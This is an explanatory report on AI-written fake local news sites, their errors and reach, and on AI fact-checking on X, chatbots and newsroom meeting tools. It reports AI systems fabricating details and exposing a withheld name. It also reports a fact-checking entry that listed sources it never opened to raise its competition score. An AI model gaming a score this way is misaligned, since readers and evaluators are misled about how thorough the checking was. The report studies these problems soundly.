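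The South Florida Standard is now offline. Its address redirects visitors to the investigation, according to Payne (2026) in *How we cracked the code on an AI-driven ‘local news outlet’*.

### Rewriting other people's reporting

In spring 2026 a site called Prism News began covering Grand Traverse County in northern Michigan. It published two to six local stories a day under the names of nearly 40 journalists, none of them human. Prism, a four-person start-up in Israel, ran more than 200 of these publications, some for counties and others for hobbies such as growing bonsai trees. Interlochen Public Radio's *Michigan’s newest newsrooms are AI machines built on others’ reporting* (2026) found that the local stories were mostly AI rewrites of other outlets' work. Prism published an article about Jonah Ezell, a young chicken farmer, without ever speaking to him, using details from a report by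 another local outlet, UpNorthLive.

Rewriting introduced mistakes. One article put Traverse City in southwest Michigan. Another gave the wrong reason for a petition to recall the county's prosecuting attorney, an error that could matter to a resident deciding whether to sign. A picture with a story about flooding showed sheriff's deputies rescuing people in a raft. No such rescue took place, so the picture was a fabrication even if no one at Prism meant to deceive.

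In Spin Class' *The Tiny Israeli Start-Up Behind Hundreds of AI Pink Slime News Sites*, Prism's Daniel Koren denied that the company copied articles and said its system gathered facts from several independent sources and wrote something new. Combining sources isn't always safer than copying. The radio station had withheld the name of a teenager attacked at a residential facility, but Prism's version of the story included it. Maxwell Howard, a reporter at the station, guessed that the software had found the name in public records. Prism removed the name after the station got in touch. The station, whose reporting Prism was using, also sent corrections to several other stories, and Prism made them.

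People can copy stories themselves and use AI to disguise the copying. Nota, a company that sells AI tools to newsrooms, launched 11 county news sites in September 2025. Poynter (2026) found more than 70 stories on these sites that used the work of at least 53 journalists without credit. One contractor, who had a target of 10 to 15 stories a day, admitted searching for news about a county and putting the results through Nota's software. In March 2026 one of the sites reported that Utah's legislature had passed a day care bill, two years after the vote.

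Nota's chief executive, Josh Brandau, put the cost of a story at less than $10. Tom Lappas, who publishes the Henrico Citizen in Virginia, said a properly reported one can cost hundreds or thousands. Most of the difference is the cost of original reporting, which Nota avoided by taking stories from papers like the Citizen and rewriting them cheaply with its software.

Rewriting software can also move a story to the wrong place. *A group of AI-generated local news websites* (Tameez, 2026) quotes the trade publication Press Gazette on a London News North story about a school in Enfield becoming apartments for older people. The story appeared to come from a Connecticut newspaper and to be about Enfield, Connecticut, not the London borough. Its other details might have been right, but a parent in north London would have had trouble checking it, because the council would have no record of the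 plan.

### A flood in Gallup

The best-documented harm to a community happened in Gallup, New Mexico, in July 2026. After monsoon rains flooded streets and damaged homes, Prism's site for McKinley County published a story about a woman drowning in floodwater, though she had died the year before. Lohmann (2026), in *As Gallup officials respond to recent flooding*, reported that the story led people to think the new floods had killed her, when they had killed no one.

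Prism also reported that two women had been robbed and beaten at the local Walmart, mentioning only further down that this happened in March 2020. The story drew about 250 shares and dozens of comments, mostly from people worried about security at the shop. City officials spent part of a meeting about the floods and a broken water main deciding to warn the public about Prism, and the police posted a warning on Facebook.

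Gallup's daily newspaper, the Independent, had closed in February after more than a century. Alex Mahadevan, who runs a media literacy project at the Poynter Institute, thought this explained why Prism did worse there. Its software could draw on reporters' work elsewhere, but in Gallup it seemed to be using Facebook posts. Zachary Metzger, who directs Medill's State of Local News project, said in Straight Arrow News' *When AI reports the news, facts don’t always get in the way* that when there is little recent news about a place, the software uses older stories without detecting that they are old.

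Metzger doesn't consider McKinley County a news desert, though. It still has a weekly, the Gallup Sun, and two public broadcasting stations, one of which got 95% of its revenue from federal funding that Congress has since cancelled. The Sun warned readers about AI misinformation, and it had broken the story of a proposed data centre that Prism later reported with the wrong date for the council's vote. But a weekly can't easily correct a rumour during a flood, which suggests that losing a daily can matter even where the county's classification on Medill's map doesn't change.

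Prism later published a story headlined "Gallup officials warn AI news is spreading flood misinformation" without mentioning that the officials were talking about Prism. *Prism News shuts down network* (Howard, 2026) reports that the company closed its whole network in August and left a message calling it an "initial experiment".

### Recordings, pictures and invented promises

A false story about a place can spread without a website. In January 2024 a recording spread through Pikesville, a Baltimore suburb. In it, the high school's principal seemed to insult Black students and Jewish families. The school system put the principal on leave, and threats followed. In late April, Baltimore County police announced that the recording was fake and arrested the school's athletic director. They alleged that he had made it with AI after the principal began looking into his use of school money. The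 athletic director later took a plea deal without admitting guilt.

A convincing recording of a private conversation is much harder to check than an invented council vote. Several Baltimore newsrooms covered the Pikesville story, but meeting minutes couldn't settle whether the principal had said those things in private, and a denial was to be expected either way. Police needed forensic audio analysts and account records from technology companies, which a local newspaper can't demand.

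In Sarasota County, Florida, someone used fabricated material to help candidates. WUSF's *Ghost Sarasota website calls fake candidate content 'parody'* (2026) described LGAI, an anonymous operation registered in Wyoming that presented itself as a neutral watchdog. It had published statements and campaign promises attributed to two challengers for the county commission, who said they had never made or approved them. More than 100 paid advertisements presented claims from LGAI and a second anonymous company as fact. None of the ads carried the disclaimer that Florida law requires on political messages made with AI.

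LGAI defended the material as parody, citing a 1988 Supreme Court ruling that protected a mock advertisement in Hustler magazine. But the Hustler advertisement was labelled as parody, while LGAI had repeatedly promised verified information from public records. Journalists at the Florida Trident uncovered the operation because it had left its working folder open on the web, with 356 files including talking points and AI-generated images. If the folder had been private, voters might have had only the two candidates' denials to go on.

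Images also spread after local crimes. When a gunman opened fire at an In-N-Out restaurant in Idaho in summer 2026, social media users shared a picture that supposedly showed the suspect holding a weapon. PolitiFact found no credible news outlet that had used the picture. ABC News had a genuine photograph from a college the suspect once attended, and it showed a different face. The fact-checkers could settle the question remotely, but only after a reporter had obtained the real photograph.

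### Fake local papers before AI

Political groups were imitating local newspapers well before ChatGPT. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism began studying these imitations in 2019, after the Lansing State Journal in Michigan exposed some. Tow Center (2022) traced most of them to Metric Media, a network of more than 1,200 websites that claimed to fill a "growing void" in community news. Prism and Nota later used much the same pitch.

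Tow Center's *“Pink Slime” Partisan journalism and the future of local news* found that most of these sites carried no locally reported content. Both progressive and conservative groups have funded such sites, though Metric Media's backers were mainly conservative and pro-business. Advocacy groups and political committees spent $14 million on the Metric Media network in 2021 and 2022, according to CJR. Besides publishing websites, the network offered Facebook advertisements, robocalls and printed newspapers that it delivered to people's homes.

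Democrats' supporters also ran partisan local news sites. In October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release, Axios' *Democrats' swing-state local news ploy* (2022) counted at least 51 sites with names such as the Milwaukee Metro Times and the Mecklenburg Herald, which mixed local sports coverage with attacks on Republican candidates.

More websites posing as local news appeared during the 2026 midterm campaign. Popular Information's *Senate Republicans launch network of fake news sites* identified at least six run by One Nation, a Republican political group, in states with important Senate races. One of them, the Alaska Navigator, registered its domain on 20 March 2026 but carried an article dated January. The group had added the article with FakerPress, a tool for filling websites with dummy content, which made the outlet look older than it was. *Websites pretending to be local news are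 boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reported on sites of unknown origin that supported Democrats in key House races.

The Markup's *Could this mysterious California news site influence the 2026 election* (2026) described the California Courier, whose stories were mostly conservative. One anonymous article cited "confidential sources" in warning against a "left-wing educator" seeking a position with an Orange County school district.

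A well-funded group could have built any of these sites in 2019. Earlier operators paid people to rewrite stories or used programs that filled in templates, and the results were often clumsy. AI improves the text and removes most of that cost, which helps a small operator like Chapin more than a group that can already spend millions.

### What the counts count

The most widely quoted count of AI-written sites comes from NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates the reliability of news sources. In March 2026 it listed 3,006 AI content farms and said the number was growing by 300 to 500 a month. A site qualifies if AI wrote a substantial portion of its content, the site doesn't clearly disclose this, and an average reader would assume people wrote it. Software from Pangram Labs flags likely sites, and NewsGuard's analysts review them to remove false positives.

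NewsGuard and Pangram both sell detection. NewsGuard licenses the list to advertisers who want to avoid the sites on it, and it announced the figure in a press release for that product. The analysts' review gives some protection against an inflated count. The count could also be too low if some operators rewrite their text enough to get past Pangram's software.

The growth rate is harder to interpret. NewsGuard said its list had more than doubled in a year. Even if all 3,006 sites had been added in that year, the average would be about 250 a month, below the 300 to 500 it was now adding, so additions must have sped up recently. More people may have been building content farms, but NewsGuard had also just started using a faster way of finding them, and some of the "new" sites could be old ones it had previously missed.

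Few of these sites seem to be about a particular town. NewsGuard says they typically have generic names such as Times Business News, and its examples of their false claims concern Coca-Cola's sponsorship of the Super Bowl and two US senators' hotel bills in Ukraine. The closest to a local category is the 358 sites, about 12% of the list, that NewsGuard links to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation that imitates local newspapers in the United States and Europe. Many of these may have been aimed at readers far from the town on the masthead.

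Prism, which caused the trouble in Gallup, had about 200 sites, and someone applying NewsGuard's disclosure test strictly could have left them all off the list. Prism said in its press materials that AI wrote its stories, and it put a small "AI" mark beside each byline that linked to an explanation. But Spin Class found no such marks on Prism's social media accounts, where many Gallup residents would have seen the story about the drowned woman.

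Axios' *Local tipping point* (2024) reported NewsGuard's finding that at least 1,265 partisan sites were posing as local news, compared with 1,213 daily newspapers. People, including Interlochen Public Radio in its story on Prism, have since repeated this as a claim that fake sites outnumber real local news organisations. That claim is false because the comparison counts only dailies. Most American newspapers are weeklies, and Medill still counts about 5,400 papers altogether.

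The figure of 1,265 also overstates how many people were producing partisan sites, since a single network accounted for most of them. Adding a hundred towns to a network like that mostly means registering a hundred domains. Asked how long it would take to build a network the size of Prism's, Mahadevan said "maybe a day?" If so, the number of sites is a poor measure of the effort behind them and a worse measure of who is reading.

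### Does anyone read them?

The misinformation researchers Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023) that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown, mainly because people who wanted false content already had plenty. The internet held far more of it than anyone could read, and a small group accounted for most of its consumption, seeking it out because it suited their politics or their distrust of institutions. Making more would therefore change little. A falsehood also has no effect until somebody sees it, and AI doesn't increase the amount of attention people have to give.

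They also doubted that better quality or personalisation would make much difference. People could already fake photographs with ordinary software, and crude fakes often worked because their audience wanted to believe them. Tailoring a message to one person takes data about that person and a way of reaching them, and research on political advertising had found that this usually brought only small gains.

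In Greene and colleagues' browsing data from 2021, partisan sites posing as local news had almost no visitors. Most figures published since then about AI sites fit the same pattern.

| Operator | Output | Reported audience | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew Chapin | 17 sites, more than 3,500 pages | More than 44,000 visitors in all | Chapin, to The Florida Trib |
| Nota | 11 county sites | "Maybe three, six, nine views" a story | Its chief executive, to Poynter |
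| Prism, whole network | More than 200 sites | Very little traffic for the vast majority | Prism, to Spin Class |
| Prism, McKinley County | One site | About 7,400 Facebook followers | Lohmann |

Chapin's total works out to about 13 visitors per page. Chapin concluded that the experiment hadn't worked very well, because search engines could tell a fake outlet from the New York Times. Koren said Google hadn't indexed many of Prism's sites.

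Most of these figures come from people with reason to make their audience sound small. Brandau was answering accusations of plagiarism and attributed the few views to Nota's own engineers, and Prism was facing criticism for its mistakes. But even if the true figures were several times higher, the audience would still be tiny.

Other owners have the opposite incentive. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) investigated Brown Brothers Media, which bought legitimate news sites and filled them with AI-generated articles by fake writers. The brothers say their sites get 50 million page views a month. That figure may be exaggerated, and it isn't for local news. But if it is even roughly right, buying an established site could solve the problem that defeated Chapin, because an old domain, such as one left behind by a closed newspaper, comes with readers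 and a search ranking that a new one lacks.

McKinley County is the other exception. It had about 73,000 residents at the 2020 census, so if all of Prism's followers lived there, they would have made up a tenth of the population. Some surely lived elsewhere, and not everyone who follows a page reads it. Even so, this is far more exposure than nine views a story.

The demand argument explains Gallup poorly, because people there wanted to know about the flood and whether it was safe to go to Walmart, and Prism's stories were among the local posts that reached them. Simon and colleagues were writing mainly about people who choose misinformation when good information is easy to get. In a town that has just lost its daily newspaper, the demand for ordinary local news may exceed the supply, and an easily produced false story can then find readers who would have preferred a true one. One county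 isn't enough to show how common this is, but it is a reason to look for the effect where a paper has recently closed rather than across the whole country.

Operators can also buy attention. LGAI bought advertisements for its Sarasota campaign, and Popular Information found One Nation's six sites through the disclosures on their Meta advertisements. Metric Media was already buying advertisements without AI. AI hasn't removed this expense, because advertising costs about the same whether a person or AI wrote the article, but an anonymous operator in a county race doesn't need many advertisements.

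Chatbots are a newer route for an article's contents to reach people who have never heard of the site. Huo reported that ChatGPT's responses were picking up the sites that boosted Democratic House candidates, while Google's products avoided promoting them. Google's filtering would help to explain why Chapin and Prism did so badly in search. If ChatGPT was less selective, a site with no visitors could still influence what a voter reads about a candidate. The number of voters who saw such answers isn't known, and the articles a chatbot links to aren't necessarily false.

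Chatbots are better at resisting some kinds of falsehood than others. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR worked with NewsGuard to write 30 questions based on false stories promoted by China, Iran and Russia, and put them to popular chatbots and the largest search engines. The chatbots did "surprisingly well". But NewsGuard had already researched and debunked those stories, and other news organisations had probably covered many of them too. A chatbot asked about a school closing in Enfield may find only one page on the subject, on London News North.

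## Can AI check claims as fast as it makes them?

A language model can invent a story about a clinic closing in seconds and write a correction just as quickly. People are much slower. During the 2022 US midterm elections, the median professional fact-check came out four days after the falsehood first appeared, as Laprevotte noted in *Needs More Ratings* (2026). But a correction also has to be right and reach the people who saw the rumour, and AI has made less difference to both.

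### The steps of an automated fact-check

Truong and Tian (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*, describe how CheckThat!, an annual competition for builders of fact-checking software, divides fact-checking into stages. The software picks out a claim worth checking, looks for an existing fact-check, gathers evidence, compares the claim with that evidence and writes an explanation. Someone then has to review the result.

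*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) describes a system like this that two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran on X, formerly Twitter. They started with posts that users had flagged as possibly misleading. One AI model searched the web and X for evidence, and a second decided whether to write a note. The second model declined 29% of the posts because readers were unlikely to see them as misleading, and another 6.9% because there wasn't enough evidence. For the rest, it wrote a short note with links. Automatic checks then rejected notes that were too long, linked to dead pages or sounded like opinion. X's users did the final review by rating the notes.

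Searching for evidence is usually the weakest stage. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (Chen, He and Li, 2026) reports that earlier systems labelled between 54% and 73% of claims correctly when they searched for their own evidence, but over 81% when given evidence that people had gathered. Chen and colleagues turned AFP's published guidelines into instructions that a model can consult as it works, such as how to handle sources that disagree. Their system labelled 69% to 77% of 491 claims correctly, depending on the model, and most of the improvement came from using the instructions during the search. They didn't test the strongest models of 2026, which would probably score higher. But no model can find a document that nobody has put online, such as the minutes of last night's county meeting.

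Tests of the writing stage are less informative. The CheckThat! contestants received a professional fact-checker's verdict and sources and only had to write the article. Truong and Tian came third out of nine teams. Their software ended articles with a list of supposedly consulted sources that it couldn't open, including pages it had already set aside as empty or irrelevant. The scoring rewarded articles for citing everything, and Truong and Tian openly describe the list as a way to improve their score. A reader who saw the list might think the checking had been more thorough than it was.

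### How a note gets onto X

The best field evidence on AI fact-checking comes from X's Community Notes, the system that Meta copied. Users who have joined the programme, called contributors, rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). An algorithm then tries to predict every rating from a simple sum:

rating ≈ average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

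The generosity term adjusts for people who call almost every note helpful. The algorithm infers viewpoints from who tends to agree with whom, and in practice they mostly follow left–right politics. If only conservatives like a note, the viewpoint term accounts for much of their approval, so the note's helpfulness score stays low. X shows a note to everyone once that score reaches 0.40, provided the note's viewpoint isn't too far to either side and it passes some smaller tests.

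The algorithm also penalises notes with few ratings, in effect by starting every note with about nine ratings of zero. It takes raters' average approval of a note, after allowing for generosity and politics, and multiplies it by k/(k + 9), where k is the number of ratings. A note with an average of 0.6 scores 0.32 with ten ratings and stays hidden. It needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40. With five ratings, even an average of 1 gives 0.36.

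X has since added a second scoring model for notes with fewer ratings. Even so, the effective minimum in June 2026 was about ten ratings, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, by X's own engineers Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026). According to Laprevotte, X publishes about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the original post.

### What happened when AI wrote the notes

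X has let AI systems propose notes since September 2025. Contributors can see which notes AI wrote, and the same algorithm decides whether AI and human notes appear. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Li and Bakker's system wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker used 108,169 ratings from 42,521 contributors to compare these with 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same posts.

| | AI notes | Human notes |
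|---|---|---|
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Notes that X showed to everyone | 13.07% | 18.02% |
| Notes that raters rejected as not helpful | 1.12% | 4.13% |
| Favourable ratings that praised the sources | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| Critical ratings that called the note unnecessary | 36.6% | 25.7% |

On average, left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning contributors all gave AI notes a larger share of "helpful" ratings than they gave human notes. After adjusting for the habits of individual raters, Li and Bakker estimated the AI notes' lead at about 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1 among neutral and left-leaning contributors, but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. Contributors who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post gave them the same rating 71% of the time. When their ratings differed, they preferred the AI note about 54% of the time.

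Fewer AI notes than human notes appeared, probably because the AI notes arrived late. X released a post to AI writers only after enough users had flagged it, while a person could write a note straight away. On posts with both kinds, two-thirds of the human notes were written before the AI note arrived, and late notes collect fewer ratings. When both arrived at about the same time, Li and Bakker found no evidence that the AI notes got fewer ratings. When they recalculated the scores using only contributors who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored a little higher, 0.21 against 0.18, but the difference in how many would have appeared wasn't statistically significant.

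AI notes did best on health claims and conspiracy theories, which have plenty of authoritative sources. They had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, where the system couldn't trace an image back to its origin or look for the hidden watermarks that some AI companies add. That is a serious weakness for local checking, because AI has made fakes like the Pikesville recording easier to produce. The system also tended to correct jokes and satire, which explains many of the complaints that a note was unnecessary.

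X's own AI writer has had better results, although the figures come from the team that built it. In June 2026, the Community Writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the notes that X showed to everyone, while using only 22% of the ratings. It does this partly by predicting which posts could earn a public note and skipping many of the others. It then checks incoming ratings every minute and deletes notes that are doing badly, sometimes after only three ratings, so contributors don't spend time on them.

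Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes appearing each day rose by 86% between the start of September 2025, just before X admitted the first AI writer, and late September 2026. Other things about X may have changed during that year, so AI may not account for the whole increase. But AI does seem to have added notes that people weren't writing. Of the posts with a public note, 42% had no note proposed by a human, while 30% had none proposed by AI.

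None of these figures measures accuracy directly. X's engineers trained one of the models behind the Community Writer on which notes people had found helpful. This training should favour true notes if raters open the links and the linked sources show whether the note is right. Miller and colleagues cite research that found 97% of a sample of notes about Covid-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate, but medical claims can be checked against an enormous published literature, unlike claims about a county budget meeting.

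### A rumour that 800 people see

AI can supply far more notes than contributors can rate. In June 2026, 54% of notes still waiting for a decision had fewer than ten ratings. The research covers X as a whole, so any conclusion about one town is an inference.

Suppose someone posts on X that the commissioners are closing the clinic, and 800 people in the county see it. A note would need ratings from at least ten of them, or one in 80. That rate would be unusually high, since X's data contain about 1.5 million raters, gathered over years from a network with hundreds of millions of users. If one in 200 viewers rated the note, it would get four ratings and stay hidden. A town that votes heavily for one party would also have few raters from the other side, whose support a note needs.

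It is also doubtful that an AI would write the note. By June 2026, a post could reach AI writers after a single user replied to ask X's chatbot, Grok, whether it was true. But only writers with a good record can see the list of such posts, and the Community Writer, the most productive AI writer on X, drops posts with too little visibility to collect ten ratings, so it skips small rumours by design. That is a sensible way to use volunteers' time, since a rating on a post with a million views probably does more good than one on a small rumour.

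Contributors elsewhere could fill the gap, since X sends some notes to people who haven't looked for them. A rater in another state could judge a note about the clinic if it linked to the meeting agenda or a story in the local weekly. Without such a link, the rater can't tell whether the note is accurate and probably shouldn't rate it.

Many local rumours also never appear on X. The Facebook group in the original example depends on Meta's version of Community Notes, which has published about 6% of proposed notes, according to Laprevotte.

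### Publishing notes by precedent

In November 2026 Laprevotte, a researcher at Harvard, proposed a way for X to decide on notes with fewer ratings. X's algorithm holds back many notes that raters like. Of about 530,000 undecided notes that had passed every test except the helpfulness score, a third had ratings good enough to pass if more of the same kind arrived. But 44% of the older notes in this group received no further ratings from established contributors after the first day.

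Under Laprevotte's rule, X would compare a new note's ratings with those of notes it has already published. For each political side, the rule measures how much support and opposition a note received, how many people rated it and how many of them were strongly partisan. X would publish the note if it did at least as well on every measure as five published notes, and if no rejected note did at least as well as it on every measure. The note would also need total support worth about eight typical ratings, and would have to pass again with one strongly hostile rating added. Because the rule compares only ratings, a note about a clinic could qualify by comparison with notes about football.

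Laprevotte tested the rule by replaying 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026. The rule would have published 35,945 notes that X didn't, raising the total by 39%. Notes that both methods published would have appeared a median of 0.9 hours earlier under the rule. X sometimes shows notes to contributors at random to get less biased ratings. In these ratings, the extra notes were rated favourably 85.8% of the time, against 86.5% for the notes that only X published.

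This would do little for the clinic. The median extra note had 50 ratings, so the rule mainly helps notes that already have a fair-sized audience. It would also make some kinds of manipulation easier. In Laprevotte's simulations, five established accounts working together could get 17.7% of the notes they targeted published, compared with 4% under X's current system. A single hostile account, though, would find it much harder to suppress a note. An anonymous operation in a county race, like the one in Sarasota, could probably manage five accounts. The replay couldn't show how people would have rated the extra notes once they were public.

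### Asking a chatbot about a county

A resident who doubts a rumour can also ask a chatbot. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check* describes a poll in which 43% of voters who had used AI for political information, or might do so, said they would use it to check claims.

Chatbots are good at checking claims when a major news organisation has covered the story. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots for two weeks in February 2026 with questions about each day's BBC reports in six languages. Four of the six answered more than 90% correctly. The questions were multiple choice, and in a smaller test without the options, accuracy was 16% to 17% lower on average. When a chatbot found the right article, it almost always gave the right answer. More than 70% of the errors came from finding the wrong source or none.

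BBC stories are easy to find online, and Suzgun and colleagues expect chatbots to do worse with less prominent outlets. Their Hindi results suggest how this might happen. Accuracy was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% for the other languages, and chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. A chatbot answering a question about one county might likewise rely on a state or national source that leaves out the important detail.

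Someone who has heard a rumour may also ask a question that assumes it is true, such as "Why are the commissioners closing the clinic?" When Suzgun and colleagues put a false detail in their questions, the chatbots' accuracy fell from 88–96% to 19–70%. The worst chatbot accepted the false detail 64% of the time.

Chatbots resist familiar falsehoods much better. For the Institute for Strategic Dialogue study *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six chatbots leading questions about election controversies in ten states, such as supposed fraud with postal votes. No chatbot endorsed the false claim more than 4% of the time. The chatbots could find plenty of earlier coverage, as they could for the foreign propaganda in NPR's test. A rumour that began this afternoon in one county is more like the altered BBC questions, because it lacks that coverage.

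*LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025), the most direct test of what AI models know about small places, asked 13 models 14,782 questions about 526 US counties, based on census data, local news and Reddit discussions. The best score on narrative questions was 56.8%, and no model got more than 15.5% of the numerical ones right. Searching the web improved the results of Google's Gemini but made those of OpenAI's GPT models worse. The test is already dated, as its newest models came out in 2025. Current ones would probably do better, particularly on figures they could look up, such as a county's median household income.

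But chatbots in 2026 still got basic public information wrong. De la Fuente and colleagues also asked them how to vote in the ten states and compared the answers with official sources. In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete. Another 12% were outdated or wrong, and most of the rest left out something a voter might need, such as a deadline. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, at 89%, and Meta's Muse Spark did worst, at 61%. The overall figure for answers in Spanish was 55%. The researchers chose states with recent rule changes or disputes, so chatbots may do better on the average state. They also questioned five of the six models through developers' interfaces, which may lack some of the safeguards in the consumer versions.

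Chatbots have improved a lot since the previous national election. PBS's *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate* described a 2024 test in which Gemini got nearly two-thirds of its answers wrong and Meta's Llama 2 invented a service for voting by text message in California. By June 2026, 84% of Gemini's answers in English were accurate and complete. The tests used different questions, but a difference that large probably reflects real improvement.

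Chatbots do worse when the answer depends on a voter's address. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Washington Post reporters Schaul and Duncan (2026) had six chatbots write more than 3,000 guides for addresses in every US county. In 48% of the guides, the chatbot didn't say which congressional district the address was in. When it did, it was wrong 22% of the time, so about one guide in nine overall put the voter in the wrong district.

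The Post traced some of the errors to websites that AI seemed to have produced. ChatGPT put an address in Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong district because it relied on myvotega.com, which labels much of its content as AI-generated. Kevin Cronin, who runs the site, was surprised that ChatGPT had cited it. "I'm just a guy with a laptop," he said. He has since fixed the error.

Officials publish the correct district for every address, so the chatbots failed to use information that was available. The States United Democracy Center (2026), which works on election administration, similarly found that nearly 1,000 answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. Developers can fix this by connecting chatbots to official data, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both announced partnerships to do so, though official data won't settle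 the clinic rumour.

### What AI fact-checks do to readers

An AI fact-check can also have unintended effects on people. In an experiment published in 2024, DeVerna and colleagues showed people true and false political headlines, some of them with a verdict from ChatGPT. The model correctly identified most of the false headlines, but its verdicts didn't make people better overall at telling true from false, while fact-checks by humans did. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly called them false, and believed false headlines more when it was unsure about them.

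That version of ChatGPT is now several generations old, and later results are more encouraging. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* describes experiments in which people who researched political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as those who searched the internet. Notes on X also seem to discourage reposting. Miller and colleagues cite a study that found a 46% drop in reposts after a note appeared on a misleading post. People wrote most of the notes in that study, but contributors rate AI notes at least as highly.

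Newer models make fewer mistakes, so they should label fewer true stories false. Uncertainty is harder to get rid of. If nobody has reported on the clinic, even a perfect chatbot should say it can't confirm the rumour. If people still take that as a hint that the story is true, as they did in the 2024 experiment, an honest answer could help the rumour spread until someone calls the county to check.

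## What have AI tools done for local newsrooms?

Checking a rumour with the county takes time, and suppliers of newsroom AI mostly promise to save time. Some of their tools find a remark in a three-hour meeting or a doubtful claim in a podcast, and leave a journalist to decide what to do next. Others write text for readers. A search tool's mistake may waste a reporter's afternoon, but the newspaper publishes a writing tool's mistake if no editor notices it.

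### Meetings that no reporter attends

Connecticut Public, a public broadcaster, follows town meetings with a system called the Public Meeting Monitor. When a participating town posts a meeting on YouTube, the software downloads the video and transcribes the audio. A language model then follows instructions the newsroom wrote to pick out up to three items from the transcript that might be news. Short summaries appear in the newsroom's internal chat channel. Reporters treat them as tips, so they still have to make calls and check facts.

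In Local Media Association's *How Connecticut Public used AI to uncover more local stories* (2026), investigative editor Jim Haddadin credits the AI monitor with the tips behind two of the broadcaster's highest-engagement stories of the year. Its tips have included unusual spending raised in a finance board discussion that first looked routine, and residents' complaints to Hartford's city council about a prominent nonprofit. The count is the newsroom's own, but it is well placed to know where a story started. Engagement is a less useful measure, because a story about one town's drains could matter a great deal there and attract few readers elsewhere.

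Hearst, which owns the San Francisco Chronicle and other newspapers, has a system called Assembly. More than 200 small programs check government websites every hour for new meeting recordings. Assembly transcribes each one and links every passage to the matching moment in the recording. Reporters can ask for a summary, put questions to the transcript or get an email when a chosen word comes up. O'Rourke reports in *Hearst's new tool harnesses AI to expand local news coverage* that Assembly transcribed 13,119 hours of meetings between May 2024 and April 2025, and that journalists requested more than 1,500 summaries.

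Listening to all the recordings would have kept six or seven people busy full-time for a year. But Hearst didn't save those hours, because nobody would have listened to most of the recordings. Stories are a better measure. The *San Francisco Chronicle*'s winning entry for an industry award, published by the Online News Association, mentions "dozens of stories" that reporters might otherwise have missed or taken much longer to find. One was about hospital delays that left patients waiting in ambulances.

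The clearest example comes from MPR News, Minnesota's public radio newsroom. Current's *Building audience trust* reports that an editor there was looking through reports from LocalLens, which transcribes and indexes public meetings, and noticed a discussion of the cost of GLP-1 drugs such as Ozempic. No reporter had attended the meeting. A colleague searched further, found the same issue in a school district across the state and wrote a story about the trend. The tool's owner and MPR News have the same parent company, as Current notes, but readers can follow every step from the recording to the story.

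Meeting-monitoring software covers only meetings that somebody records and posts online. If a county commission doesn't post its meetings, the software can't flag a discussion about a clinic.

### What the summaries leave out

Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University, led an independent test of AI summaries, described in CJR's *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (2025). Her team gave four chatbots the written records of council and other local meetings in Cleveland; Long Beach, New York; and Clayton County, Georgia. They requested three short and three long summaries of each meeting, ran every request five times and compared the results with human-written summaries.

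In summaries of about 200 words, three of the four chatbots included more facts than people did and invented almost none. In summaries of about 500 words, the chatbots included around half the facts in the human versions and invented more than they had in the short ones. People took three to four hours to write each long summary, and the chatbots took about a minute.

That overstates how much time a small newsroom would save, since it would never have spent four hours summarising a routine meeting. Schellmann still recommends that a person check the facts. But newer models are better than the ones tested and would probably leave out less.

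Omissions from a summary matter most when a reporter wants to confirm that something didn't happen. Suppose the commissioners spent two minutes of Tuesday's meeting on the clinic's lease. A summary that omits this can be accurate in every sentence, but a reporter who relies on it will tell readers that the clinic didn't come up. Searching the full transcript for "clinic" is safer, although it fails if the commissioners only called it "the Elm Street building".

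Software that chooses what is newsworthy can miss things too. *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams* (2025) measured this with examples of AI in use, not with local government. Over a week, an OpenAI model extracted 274 examples from 89 articles, and both the model and a researcher scored how newsworthy each was. The researcher agreed with about half of the model's high ratings (a precision of 0.50), and the model found half of the examples that the researcher rated highly (a recall of 0.50). A run took about 12 minutes and cost about 15 cents.

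If the tool is cheap enough, an editor can put up with a list in which half the tips are poor. Missing half the stories is more serious in a county where no reporter attended the meeting, because nobody will know what the software skipped. A newsroom that treats the tips as a complete account of the meeting would overestimate how much it knows.

The Beam, an Arizona news outlet, lets parents ask chatbots about school board transcripts. A student intern put the same four questions to each chatbot and compared the answers with the transcripts. According to OpenAI, which has an interest in a good result, the bots hadn't made up any quotations, but they sometimes drew on an earlier meeting when asked about the latest one. Prism's site made a similar mistake in Gallup when it reported an old death as a new one. The Beam, though, tells its users to check the original video.

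### A searchable statehouse

CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom that covers California's state government, launched Digital Democracy, a free public database, in April 2024. It brings together what people say in legislative hearings, how legislators vote, the bills they introduce and the money they receive. Student employees check the AI transcripts of the hearings and match each statement to its speaker, which the AI couldn't do when the project began. With the speakers identified, a reporter can see when someone testifying against a bill represents an organisation that gave money to the committee's chair.

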